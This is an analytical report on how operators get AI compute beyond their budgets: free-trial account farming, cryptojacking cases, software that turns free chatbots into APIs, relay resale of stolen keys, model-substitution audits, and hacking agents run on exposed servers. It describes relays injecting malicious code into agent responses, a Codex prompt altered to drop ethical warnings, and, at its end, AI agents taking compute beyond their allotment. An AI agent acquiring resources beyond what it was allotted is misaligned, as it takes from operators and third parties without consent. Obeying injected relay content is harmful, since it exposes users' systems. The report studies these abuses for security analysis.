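An operator with no money and no stolen key can still use the free allowances that companies offer to attract customers. Most are small. Kiro, a coding tool from AWS, gives free users 50 credits a month, and Notion AI gives a limited number of free responses before prompting the user to upgrade, as Hou and colleagues note. In July 2026, according to Okta, AWS offered new customers $100 of credit that they could spend on AI models, and another $100 for completing certain activities. Companies intend each person to have one allowance, but someone who opens 100 accounts may get 100 allowances.

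If an operator opens *N* accounts, the inequality for the budget limit becomes

*C* ≤ (*M* + *N*(*v* − *f*)) / *p*

where *v* is the list-price value of the allowance on each account and *f* is what the operator pays to open one, for instance for an email address or a phone number. As before, *C* is the agent's compute, *M* the operator's own money and *p* the price of a unit of compute. If accounts cost nothing to open, the operator's money hardly matters, and the main limit is how many accounts the provider lets through. If they cost something, the operator has to pay for them first, so *Nf* can't exceed *M*. An operator who spends the whole budget on accounts gets *v*/*f* times as much compute as the money would buy honestly.

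Suppose an account costs $1 to open and comes with $8 of usage. An operator with $200 could get $1,600 of compute. At $5 per million tokens, that is enough for 32 agent tasks of 10 million tokens each, compared with four at list price. Each task would use up more than six accounts, but the operator could switch accounts partway through a task because every request contains the whole record of the work.

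The owner of a stolen key may notice a large bill, but a provider facing free-trial abuse has to work out that many small, ordinary-looking accounts belong to one person. The provider also bears the loss. Many AI products run on another company's model, so their makers pay for every token a fake customer uses.

### Mining on free accounts

In October 2022 Sysdig exposed PurpleUrchin, an operation that mined cryptocurrency on machines that online services lend to software developers. GitHub, for example, gave each free account 2,000 minutes a month (about 33 hours) on a machine with two processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. Morin (2022), in *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions*, reported more than 30 accounts at GitHub, 2,000 at Heroku and 900 at Buddy. Unit 42's *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, from January 2023,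 reported more than 130,000 accounts, including 100,723 at Heroku. The count is much higher, probably because Unit 42 had collected more than 250 gigabytes of the group's data. At its peak in November 2022, the group opened three to five GitHub accounts a minute.

Morin estimated that mining one Monero coin, then worth about $137, would take several thousand free accounts and about $103,000 of GitHub's machine time. That is about $750 for each dollar mined, compared with $53 in Sysdig's study of TeamTNT. Much of the difference is probably due to GitHub's prices. Morin valued a free account at $15 a month, or about 45 cents an hour for two cores, while the 16-processor machines in the AWS campaign of November 2025 cost about 60 cents an hour. Morin calls the $15 a cost to GitHub but based it on what GitHub charges paying customers, so the real cost was probably lower.

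The $137 is also an illustration, not what the group earned. PurpleUrchin mined obscure coins such as Tidecoin, which Morin thought barely profitable, and neither Sysdig nor Unit 42 reports its total income. Morin put free accounts at services other than GitHub at $7 to $10 a month, so a rough ceiling for the Heroku accounts is $700,000 to $1 million of machine time, assuming every account ran for a full month. The true figure is probably much lower, because free accounts often don't last that long. At GitHub, the group used each of its project pages for only a day or two.

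These machines would have been nearly useless for running an AI agent, since only a very small model fits in 8 gigabytes of memory. Free access to a company's own AI models avoids this problem.

PurpleUrchin used paid services as well as free allowances. Unit 42 found accounts with unpaid balances and concluded that the group had signed up with fake or stolen cards, used the machines and left before paying. One of the largest balances Unit 42 found was only $190, though it suspected that there were bigger ones elsewhere.

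### Charles Parks's unpaid cloud bills

A provider that bills after use can lose far more per account. From January to August 2021, Charles Parks of Omaha, Nebraska, obtained more than $3.5 million of computing from two cloud providers without paying, and used it to mine nearly $1 million of cryptocurrency. *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, 2025) describes how Parks registered accounts under various names and companies. He falsely told one provider that he was building an online training business for 10,000 simultaneous students.

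Prosecutors said in *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024) that Parks had tricked the providers into raising his service levels and deferring his bills. Reddick's *Nebraska man allegedly defrauded cloud providers of millions via cryptojacking* reports that the indictment alleged he set up five accounts at one provider, and twice began using a new account within a day of losing the previous one. DCD's *Nebraska man indicted for defrauding two cloud providers in cryptojacking scheme* puts the losses at $2.5 million for one provider and more than $969,000 for the other. Prosecutors didn't name the providers, but their descriptions fit Amazon and Microsoft. Even if the five accounts were at the provider with the smaller loss, it lost an average of at least $190,000 on each, a thousand times the $190 balance that Unit 42 found.

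Parks pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2024. In August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison, ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz, and left the amount of restitution to be set later.

Parks used about $3.50 of computing for each dollar of cryptocurrency he mined, a much better return than TeamTNT's. A thief today would struggle to match that return because the coins Parks mined included Ether, which people could still mine in 2021 but can't now.

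Someone who repeated the fraud today could skip the mining and spend the $3.5 million on AI models, enough for 700 billion tokens at $5 per million. Persuading a provider to extend that much credit would be harder. The most likely target would be a cloud company that still bills after use, but it might not give an invented business a high quota. Emily Glassberg Sands, head of data and AI at the payments company Stripe, said in Every's *How Stripe is building for an agent native world* that customers who never pay can use thousands or tens of thousands of dollars of AI compute in a month, or sometimes an hour.

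### Software that turns free chatbots into APIs

Companies usually offer their free AI models through websites and apps designed for people to type in, but an agent's software needs an API. Hou and colleagues at Huazhong University of Science and Technology studied programs that get around this by passing requests from other software to a free AI product and returning its answers. They call this "LLM service freeloading" when it breaks the provider's conditions. Their definition excludes programs that use only paid subscriptions, official developer APIs or models on the user's own machine.

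They began by searching GitHub, Google, Reddit and a Chinese forum by hand for candidate projects. Of the first 100 they examined, 76 fitted the definition. Two researchers independently judged 70 of the 100 and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.919, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

The 76 projects showed them what to look for in a larger search. They ran 24 queries on GitHub, which returned 5,181 different projects, and then narrowed these down in stages:

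- They removed 149 that were only lists or tutorials, leaving 5,032.
- They kept the 1,216 that offered an API in one of the three most common formats, those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Gemini.
- They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to trace each request through the code, and kept the 767 projects in which it reached an AI model and the answer came back.
- They checked the providers' price pages and product documents, and kept the 510 projects that used a free tier, trial or promotional credit.

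The researchers then reviewed all 510 by hand and confirmed 507. They also checked 100 of the rejected projects and found two that they should have kept. If that rate holds across the roughly 4,500 rejected projects, the search missed about 90, though two cases are too few for a precise estimate. After merging the results with the first 76 and removing duplicates, they had 513 projects.

These contained 1,588 inference paths, which are routes in the code for sending a request to an AI service and returning the answer. Many were close variants, so Hou and colleagues grouped those in the same project that used the same API format, service and access method, leaving 682 combinations. The paths led to 64 services, of which 51 had a free tier, 24 a trial and 18 promotional credits (some had more than one). About half of the projects used at least one of the DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen and ChatGPT chatbot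 websites. The 64 services also included the restaurant chain Chipotle's customer-support chatbot.

Developers created 477 of the 513 projects, or 93%, in 2026, and almost half of the total between August and October. The practice is clearly growing, but the 93% may exaggerate how fast, because the search couldn't find older projects that GitHub or their owners had already deleted. Many of the new projects are also copies or soon fall idle. Ninety projects shared parts of their development history with others in the sample. The researchers could follow 199 projects for three full months after the month of creation, and 55% of those had no further changes. The median project had one star (GitHub's equivalent of a "like"), while the top ten had 89% of all the stars.

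The most important finding for the budget limit is that 304 paths (19.1%) could select or rotate accounts. One project that Hou and colleagues examined closely kept a pool of free accounts for a Google coding tool and used the first one with enough quota left. Another project needed no accounts because it used the access ChatGPT gives visitors who haven't logged in. 210 paths converted a chatbot's plain text into the structured tool calls that agents rely on, so some of this software can probably support agents as well as chat.

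However, the study counts code rather than tokens, so it can't show how much free compute anyone obtained. A program that can rotate accounts needs someone to supply them, and many users may have supplied only one. There is some evidence of heavier use. In April 2026, one project's maintainer complained that people were registering DeepSeek accounts in bulk and using the software to serve others.

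Hou and colleagues also read the terms they could obtain, which covered 62 services, and looked for rules against automated access, account sharing, passing the service on to others, getting round usage limits, and using several accounts or claiming free offers repeatedly. Fifty-eight services explicitly prohibited at least one of these. Counting rules that apply only in certain circumstances, 57 restricted automated access, but only 35 restricted multiple accounts or repeated claims. The researchers point out that a service without such a rule doesn't necessarily allow the practice. Many of the other services also have rules against getting round usage limits that could cover it. Still, opening a second free account may only break a contract, which is very different from stealing a key.

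### Fake sign-ups at AI companies

Firms that screen sign-ups can see how often people try to open fake accounts. They also sell protection against fake accounts, so they have a reason to emphasise the problem.

Okta recorded more than 105,000 automated attempts to sign up to an AI video company that offered free trials. They came from 251 internet addresses, an average of about 420 attempts each. Okta's technical report gives the period as 1 June 2023 to 1 July 2026, but *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), an article for Okta, describes it as one month in 2026. The "2023" is most likely a misprint for 2026. The total works out at about 3,500 attempts a day over one month, but fewer than 100 a day over three years. Okta doesn't report how many attempts succeeded.

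Stripe can see abuse more broadly because it handles payments for many AI companies. Hou and colleagues cite its March 2026 finding that 7.4% of customer sign-ups at AI companies were suspected cases of one person using several accounts, and Sands also put the share at about 7%. Stripe's April 2026 talk, *How AI changes the fight against fraud*, put it at 14% of new accounts. Abuse may have risen between the two analyses, or Stripe may have changed what it counts. Subscription Insider's *Stripe's AI Commerce Launches Put New Pressure on Subscription Checkout* reports a higher figure, with "bad actors" making one in six attempted sign-ups, but that may include other kinds of fraud.

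Estimates of growth also differ. Lin and Wang report in *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse* that Stripe's models detected 6.2 times as many abusive trials in February 2026 as in November 2025. Sands described a fourfold rise over six months. Stripe was improving its detection during this period, so some of the increase may be abuse that it would have missed earlier.

Lin and Wang also give the best evidence of what a single trial is worth. In two months, Stripe blocked more than 550,000 risky trials at four AI companies and estimated that this saved them $4.4 million in compute, or about $8 per trial. Sands described a company that spent more, at $25 per trial. Only 4% of its trial users went on to pay, so it spent $625 on trials for every paying customer. Most of its trial users were abusing the trials.

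Small sums like these add up if one person can open enough accounts. In the most extreme case Stripe described, an AI company discovered in 2025 that one user had opened more than 86,000 accounts and never made a legitimate payment. Stripe didn't say how much compute the user got. At $8 an account, the compute would have cost the company about $690,000, enough to buy 138 billion tokens at $5 per million, or nearly 14,000 agent tasks of 10 million tokens each. The actual amount could be much smaller if the company caught most of the accounts early, or larger if each trial was worth more than $8. But even a tenth of $690,000 would be far more than most individuals could spend on AI agents.

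Jacob Witt, a product manager at the AI coding company Cursor, said in the same talk that the inference cost of the company's free trials had approached or exceeded that of some groups of paying customers. Cursor first required a payment card and later ended the trials, leaving a free plan that allows perhaps "a couple of requests". Cursor also lost money because it didn't charge for requests that ended in an error, and users exploited this to get finished work for free. The loss was minor when an agent request cost two or three cents, but a request that runs for 20 or 30 minutes can now cost $100.

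Small companies have the same problem. Vo (2026), in *How I fight token fraud as a solo founder*, describes losing tens of thousands of dollars in a year at ChatPRD, an AI service for product managers that Vo runs alone. Fraudsters claimed free trials repeatedly, resold promotional codes and connected a tool that turned the service into a "24/7 compute worker". They apparently used some of the compute to make maps for the games Roblox and Fortnite. So even a product built for one profession can supply general-purpose compute if it runs on a capable model.

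Some credits are large enough that an operator wouldn't need thousands of accounts. Kirk notes that Google offers AI startups up to $350,000 in credits and Anthropic up to $100,000. Startups have to apply, which makes these credits harder to obtain in bulk, but one successful application to Google could be worth as much as 3,500 of AWS's $100 credits. Resellers seek both kinds of credit, and one reseller, Poison Claude, pools accounts that hold the AWS credits.

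People who can pay may also use fake accounts because providers won't accept them as customers. The most common email domain in Okta's sign-up data was qq.com, which is popular in China, and Okta considers it highly probable that users there were bypassing regional restrictions.

### The campaigns against Claude

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using fake accounts on a far larger scale to get round such restrictions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Distillation means training a weaker model on the output of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distil their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid what it says the three companies did.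 Their requests focused on reasoning, coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic says it identified each company "with high confidence" from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. This is fairly specific evidence, but Anthropic didn't publish the underlying records. It also competes with all three companies, and used the announcement to argue for restrictions on exporting advanced chips. Lichtenberg (2026), in the Fortune article *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, reports a sceptical reaction online. Much of it concerned Anthropic's own use of other people's work to train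 Claude, which has no bearing on whether the accounts existed. The article quotes no reply from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax.

The three companies probably didn't need free compute. Anthropic doesn't say how many tokens they used, but if an average exchange took 10,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would cost about $800,000 at $5 per million tokens. A company that trains large AI models could afford that. But Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so they couldn't have bought access openly whatever their budget.

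Someone also seems to have paid for much of the usage. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, an average of more than 3,400 exchanges each, which is more than a typical free allowance would cover. It also found shared payment methods among DeepSeek's accounts, and says the companies went through commercial resellers. They may not have paid full price, because fraudsters often exploit Anthropic's programmes for startups, education and security research, and some of these accounts may have come with free credits. But the fake accounts mainly let the companies buy a service that they already had the money for but were not allowed to buy, so the campaigns are much better evidence that people can evade an access rule than that they can exceed a budget.

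They do show how many accounts one organisation can run. One reseller's network had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts operating at once, and replaced them as Anthropic banned them. If each account had come with $8 of free usage, the network would have had $160,000 of compute to give away or sell. Anthropic doesn't report how much of the network's usage was free, so Stripe's user with 86,000 accounts and no legitimate payments is still the stronger evidence that someone can get compute beyond their budget this way.

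## The resale market for cheap model access

Stealing a key takes some skill, and opening hundreds of fake accounts takes time and usually special software, but anyone can buy access from someone who has already done the work for a small payment. A few capable thieves and fraudsters can therefore supply thousands of people who could not have got the compute themselves. How much extra compute buyers get for their budget depends on the discount and on what the seller actually delivers.

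### From a stolen key to a paying customer

Muncaster reports that Google has noticed a "division of labor" in this trade. Some criminals break in and steal access, while others run "LLM Mixers", Google's name for relays that pool stolen access and resell it.

The first step is to find access, for example by searching public code for keys or scanning the internet for exposed servers. The next is to check that it works. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) describes a group that found keys in public code and tested them with very small requests. Working keys then go into a relay, whose owner finds customers, often on Telegram or Discord.

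Relays matter to resellers because a single stolen key has a quota and stops working when the owner notices the theft. A relay spreads its customers' requests over many keys, gives each customer a separate key to the relay itself, and tracks each customer's usage. The software is free and legal, since companies also need to share out their own keys. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Real Money, Fake Models* that 11 of the 17 relays they identified ran on open-source programs of this kind.

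Buyers have to do very little. Customers of one seller, Poison Claude, receive a key and enter it in the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which then sends its requests through the relay.

One person can do several of these jobs. In another of Google's cases, an intruder connected a company's AI access directly to a resale service, and the service's customers used up the company's quota.

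### Three sellers

Jet Night sells an "unlimited" plan for about $60 a month, supposedly with access to the most advanced models. Markovic reports that a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, and that Google believes Jet Night could profit at that price only by using stolen keys. The price alone doesn't prove this, because other sellers offer bigger discounts without stealing keys. But Google also linked Jet Night to a thief who supplied it with stolen keys, which cost the victim nearly $1 million. The service has announced several outages, which Google thinks happened when victims discovered the thefts and cancelled their keys. Google's figures don't include the number of customers.

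Poison Claude is more open about its supply. According to Okta, it tells customers on its website that it pools accounts holding promotional credits, such as AWS's $100, and charges 5% to 15% of the official price per token. At those rates, an account with $100 of credit brings in only $5 to $15, so the seller has to get each account for less to make a profit. Okta thinks the accounts probably come from fraudulent sign-ups.

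A configuration mistake revealed that the service had 881 users, 872 of them active. "Active" probably means that the account is still open, since hardly any service has 99% of its customers using it at once. Okta doesn't report the seller's income. If each active user spent $20 a month at 10% of the official price, together they would use about $174,000 of compute a month at list price, exhausting more than 1,700 accounts with $100 each. Even a small relay could therefore need mass sign-ups to keep running.

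Poison Claude also sells monthly plans that limit the number of prompts but not the number of tokens. These plans suit agents unusually well because a task of a hundred rounds can use 10 million tokens but counts as only a hundred requests. The seller loses money on such customers, so it has a reason to shorten the conversation record or switch to a cheaper model.

The third seller is the marketplace behind Operation Bizarre Bazaar, which Pillar Security described in January 2026. It advertised access to more than 30 AI providers at 40% to 60% below the usual price and accepted cryptocurrency and PayPal. Pillar traced it to someone using the name "Hecker", partly because the site's administration page displayed that name in its greeting.

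Pillar's decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions, an average of 972 a day. That count reflects demand for access to exposed servers, but it is a poor measure of the marketplace's size. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate group looking for servers connected to companies' files and databases. Pillar gives no figures for customers or sales, and it doesn't say how much of the access on offer came from exposed servers, which would mostly supply small open-weight models.

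Even at the lowest of these prices, customers pay more for a dollar of compute than the two cents it would earn from mining. However, a thief who supplies a relay presumably gets only part of that money.

Some sellers cheat the buyer. Okta contacted one who offered an account at an AI video company for $40 and claimed it would become a paid membership when the free trial ended. The account was only a trial, and a criminal forum had already banned the seller for fraud.

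### The Chinese relay market

The largest market appears to be in China, where relays are called "transfer stations". Okta found that Chinese-language sellers seem to outnumber English-language ones and operate on a much larger scale. The anonymous article *Half the ‘AI APIs’ You’re Buying Are Lying to You* (2026) gives estimates ranging from tens of thousands of relays to more than 150,000, but says nobody has done a proper count.

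Resellers get their access both legally and illegally. Willison (2026) summarises an investigation by Matt Lenhard, which found resellers using free trials, companies' unprotected customer-support chatbots, stolen payment cards, and chargebacks, in which a customer uses a service and then has the payment reversed. Lenhard's main source was a thread on a Chinese forum, so his findings are better evidence of which methods resellers use than of how common each one is.

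Other sellers split a subscription among several buyers. In the anonymous article's example, five people each pay $55 for a share of one $200 Claude subscription, and the seller keeps the remaining $75. The article says such a subscription could provide usage worth thousands of dollars at API prices. If it provided $2,000 of usage, each person's share would be worth $400, about seven times what they paid. The provider gets one subscription fee for five people's use, though nothing is stolen from a third party. The article says Anthropic has largely blocked this use of subscriptions since January 2026.

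Some companies resell access legally, with the providers' permission. They usually charge the official price or slightly more, so an operator who buys from them gets no extra compute for the same budget.

Many buyers want access they can't get directly. According to the same article, OpenAI blocked its API in mainland China in July 2024, and Anthropic barred companies that are more than half Chinese-owned in September 2025. Some customers are academic researchers. Zhang and colleagues examined code published with papers from two 2024 AI conferences and found 92 projects that used AI models through an API, 21 of them through a relay. They eventually linked the 17 relays to 187 papers, most by authors in places such as China where providers restrict access.

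These buyers may pay the full price or more. One relay in the study charged the official rate for GPT-5 and about seven times the official rate for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A buyer who pays more than the official rate gets less compute for the same money. The size of the Chinese market is therefore weak evidence that many people are getting compute beyond their budgets.

Anonymity is another motive. The provider sees the relay's account and often only the relay's internet address, and many relays accept cryptocurrency and ask for no personal details. Sysdig reported in 2024 that sellers were serving people banned by AI companies and customers in countries under sanctions. Some of the demand comes from criminals who run agents. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* that the security company Bitsight found an autonomous hacking tool that runs on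 stolen keys for sale on criminal forums.

### Which model answers

A customer who pays a relay for GPT-5 sees only text and can't easily tell which model wrote it. Two research teams have compared relays' answers with those of the official models to check whether the relays provide the models they sell.

Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany, bought access to eight models at each of three relays, for 24 combinations in all. They tested each with LLMmap, a program that sends a model a set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was a different model from the one on sale. In three more, the closest match was the model on sale, but the relay's answers differed substantially from the official ones.

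The program was fairly reliable when the researchers tested it on services whose models they knew, wrongly flagging 3% of honest services and missing 5% of substitutions. The 45.83% is a share of relay-and-model combinations, but *Half the ‘AI APIs’ You’re Buying Are Lying to You* wrongly presents it as a share of providers. Each of the three relays passed with some models and failed with others.

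Many of the 11 mismatches also don't look like attempts to save money. In four, the relay appeared to supply a newer or more powerful model than the buyer had ordered, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini, though some of these may be misidentifications of closely related models. In another, it appeared to supply a different version of the same DeepSeek model. In the remaining six, a quarter of the 24, it appeared to supply a clearly weaker model. For example, one relay's GPT-4o-mini looked like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model.

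In two of those six cases, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, another small open-weight model, yet it scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics test. Qwen2.5-7B scored 3% when the researchers ran it on the same test. A model as small as GLM-4-9B is very unlikely to have come so close to GPT-5, so the two relays were probably serving something else.

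Relays that served the right model could still give poor answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed LLMmap's check at all three relays, but its score on medical exam questions fell from 83.82% to about 37%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the relays may have reduced the model's reasoning to save money. However, all three relays matched the official service's answers between 49.57% and 49.65% of the time. Such similar rates seem more likely to come from a shared cause, such as a common supplier or a limit that cut answers short, than from three separate decisions to save money.

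The researchers found no link between a relay's price and its loss of accuracy, but with only 24 cases they could easily have missed a moderate one.

The second audit, *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026), tested ten commercial gateways without naming them. The term "gateway" covers legitimate relays as well as dubious ones. The researchers asked each model 55 questions five times, for 275 answers per model, and used software trained on official answers to judge whether each answer came from the advertised model.

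The software recognised 97% of the official GPT-5's answers. It recognised between 89% and 97% of answers from five of the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, and these five were probably serving the real model. The other four scored 13%, 35%, 48% and 71%. A middling score may mean that a gateway sends only some requests to the real model, but unusual settings could also make genuine answers harder to recognise. The gateway that scored 35% for GPT-5 scored 90% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

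Lin and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o could remember facts in five runs of a 25-turn conversation. It passed every check through OpenAI's own API and nearly every check through most gateways, but through the worst gateway it passed only one of the five checks at turn 24. That gateway may have been dropping older text or using a weaker model. Either would be a serious problem for an agent on a long task.

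Eight of the ten gateways billed correctly for GPT-4o according to their own prices, and one overcharged by 63%. But none was more than a few per cent cheaper than OpenAI, and four cost roughly three to five times as much.

So neither audit provides much evidence about sellers with very large discounts. These sellers have different incentives from a relay that pays for its tokens and saves money with every substitution. A seller with stolen keys has no usage bill to reduce, but substitution makes the keys last longer. If the keys suddenly stop working, the seller has to find others, switch to another model or shut down. Substitution could be rarer or more common at Jet Night or Poison Claude than in the audits, but nobody has published a test of either seller.

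### What the seller sees and can change

A relay has to read a prompt to forward it. Okta warns that the seller could leak or sell what customers send, and cites reporting by the newsletter ChinaTalk that selling prompts is an important source of extra income. An agent may send its operator's source code, private documents and passwords. Some customers use relays to stay anonymous to the AI company, but the seller, who may be a criminal, can still see what they send. Zhang and colleagues found that individuals who didn't properly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 relays.

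A relay can also change the model's answer before the agent receives it. According to the anonymous article, the study *Your Agent Is Mine* tested 428 relays and found that nine inserted malicious code and another 17 used decoy AWS credentials that the researchers had let them see. The article got the CISPA figure wrong, so these numbers should be treated with caution too. The danger is still plausible, because an agent that runs commands without asking for approval would also run any that the relay had added.

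Service can stop without warning. Jet Night had outages, and four of the 17 relays Zhang and colleagues studied had closed by the time they finished their paper. An agent can often switch to another seller, but the buyer may lose any money paid in advance, and a buyer defrauded in an illegal market can hardly go to the police.

### What a low price buys

These defects reduce the value of a discount. Suppose a relay charges a fraction *d* of the official price, and a share *q* of the compute it sells comes from the advertised model. The inequality for the budget limit then becomes

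*C* ≤ *qM* / (*dp*)

where *C* now counts only genuine compute and *p* is the official price. For each dollar paid, the operator gets *q*/*d* dollars of genuine compute at list price. The table shows the results if every request reaches the right model and if only half do.

| Seller | Price as a share of the official price | Value per $1 if all is genuine | Value per $1 if half is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
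| Poison Claude | 5–15% | $6.70–$20 | $3.30–$10 |
| Bizarre Bazaar marketplace | 40–60% | $1.70–$2.50 | $0.80–$1.30 |
| Jet Night | 24–60% of a subscription | $1.70–$4.20 | $0.80–$2.10 |
| Relay charging the official price | 100% | $1 | $0.50 |

Half is a pessimistic assumption, roughly in line with the share of mismatches that Zhang and colleagues found. It also treats a substitute's answers as worthless, which is too harsh for simple tasks but may be too generous for difficult ones, because a few bad answers can spoil a long piece of work. Jet Night's row could also be too low. If its plan were really unlimited, a customer who ran agents all day would get far more than an ordinary subscription provides.

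Agents also lose some of the discount because relays use caching less. In Lin and colleagues' memory test, OpenAI's own API read 49% of the input from its cache, while the gateways read between 0% and 35%. Pooling may be part of the reason, since a relay that moves a conversation from one account to another can lose the cached text.

Suppose cached text costs a tenth of the normal price and makes up 80% of an agent's input. An official customer then pays 28% of the full price for input (20% for the new text and 8% for the cached). A relay with no caching that charges 40% of the full price would cost more than buying directly, despite its 60% discount. At Poison Claude's 5% to 15%, the input would still be about two to six times cheaper than buying directly, but not the seven to twenty times implied by the advertised discount, even if every answer came from the right model.

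## Agents that ran on compute their operator did not pay for or allot

Stolen and cheap model access removes the budget limit on agents only if people use it to run them, and most of the prompts Sysdig recorded in 2024 were for role-play. Since then, researchers have documented several agents that used compute their operators had not paid for or allotted to them. In some cases, a person directed the agent to a stranger's server. In others, the agent took compute from its operator or a third party without being told to.

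### Operators who ran agents on strangers' servers

Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security for AI agents, set up decoys that looked like exposed servers. Between March and May 2026, it caught three people trying to use them to run agents, and it dates all three visits to 19 and 20 March. Each visitor ran the agent software on their own computer and sent its requests to the decoy, expecting it to supply the model.

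One visitor was using Strix, an agent for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The visitor told it to attack a well-known French auction site. A person seems to have been steering the agent, since it received repeated commands to try again. Zenity blocked the attempt before the agent could complete anything. Strix's instructions to the model include a statement that it has full authorisation, so that statement is not evidence that the auction site had agreed.

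Another visitor used HexStrike AI, which lets a model operate more than 150 hacking tools. The visitor checked which models the decoy offered and sent the decoy the tools' descriptions, but never named a target.

The last visitor connected OpenAI's Codex with altered instructions that told the model it was an auditor with legal authority and should not give ethical warnings. Zenity thinks the visitor wanted to work out how certain websites function from their code. In 18 requests, the visitor sent only greetings and other test messages. The visitor also accidentally revealed a GitHub account and a web development project, and so may have been a programmer looking for a free coding agent rather than a professional criminal.

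None of the three agents is known to have achieved anything. Their visits show that people try to run agents on exposed servers, but Zenity doesn't say how many decoys it had, so we can't tell how common this is.

The Strix case shows why free compute might appeal to such an operator. The prompt was 140,000 characters long, or roughly 35,000 tokens, and included an instruction to expect at least 2,000 steps. Because the software resends the prompt at every step, those steps would use 70 million input tokens, not counting any growth in the record of the work. At $5 per million tokens, one attack would cost $350, or perhaps $35 with good caching, while using an exposed server would be free. But a model small enough to run on a typical exposed server might be unable to process such a long prompt, let alone do useful work for 2,000 steps.

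*LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes a much longer use of an exposed server, which Sysdig observed in June 2026. An automated hacking tool used the model on a misconfigured Ollama server for about eight and a half hours from 12 June, and for another six and a half hours on 14 June. The tool divided an attack into stages, from identifying a target's software to searching captured files for passwords, and relied on the model's decisions throughout. Sysdig could see the requests, each of which contained the tool's instructions for that stage.

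The operator was still building the tool, adding some stages and rewriting others during the first session. The tool's targets were all on private networks. Two were fictitious applications the operator had set up for practice, and others had addresses matching those of HackTheBox, a training service for hackers. Clark says the operator's intention is unclear and the tool could have a legitimate use, although using the server without permission was illegal. The tool sent the model well over a hundred requests to search captured files for passwords, so it was apparently getting files from some of the practice machines, but Clark gives no success rate.

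The tool requested seven models by name from the server. Three were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which an Ollama server doesn't host. Clark infers that the operator had switched from a paid API to the free server. The other four were open-weight models. Three were small, with 4 to 8 billion weights, and the fourth was a 70-billion-weight model that someone had altered to stop it refusing requests.

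Models of this size already cost paying customers close to nothing to run, although Clark concludes that the cost of running such tools is "collapsing toward zero" for anyone willing to steal compute. OpenAI has sold GPT-4o-mini, one of the seven, for 15 cents per million input tokens. If the tool made 5,000 requests of 5,000 tokens each in its 15 hours, the input would have cost less than $4. Saving so little is a weak reason to use a stranger's server, so the operator may have cared more about avoiding an account that a provider could trace or close, or about using a model that wouldn't refuse.

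Clark also mentions an attack from May 2026 in which an agent reached a victim's internal database. Sysdig saw what the agent did but not the model behind it, which ran elsewhere, so nobody outside the operation knows who paid for the model. When an agent breaks into a real company, the company usually can't see whose account paid for the agent's inference. Investigators can see that an agent is using someone else's model when they control or monitor the server, but the agents they catch that way have mostly been blocked, unfinished or practising.

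The best evidence that cheap or stolen access supports real attacks comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency that sells no security products. In a statement on 24 November 2026, reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC said attackers had used agent frameworks originally written to test defences against organisations in several sectors. It attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to the wide availability of these frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

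The two options in that statement affect the budget limit differently. An attacker who rents a machine to run an open model pays for the compute and so stays within the limit, although the low price means the same budget buys more. An attacker who buys stolen or fraudulent access from a reseller can get more than the same money would buy legitimately, but the NCSC doesn't say how many attackers did this. Martin also reports an FBI warning that criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the most prominent of the frameworks. State-sponsored groups can presumably afford to pay for models, so an attack by one of them would be weak evidence of what a poor operator can do.

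### Exceeding an allotment and exceeding the operator's means

Operators usually allot an agent much less than they could afford. If *A* is the money allotted to the agent and *M* is all the money the operator could spend on it, an agent that keeps to its allotment satisfies

*C* ≤ *A* / *p*, where *A* ≤ *M*

As before, *C* is the agent's compute and *p* is the price of a unit of compute. An agent that takes more from its own operator can raise *C* above *A*/*p*, but normally not above *M*/*p*, because the operator still has to pay. If the account is billed after use, though, the agent could run up a bill larger than its operator can ever pay and leave the provider with the loss. *M*/*p* also doesn't limit an agent that takes compute from a third party.

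Two documented agents used compute beyond their allotment, but not more than their operators could afford. The earlier case, from December 2025, appears in *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on ROME, an open-source model for agents. ROME's developers trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training software rewards successful attempts.

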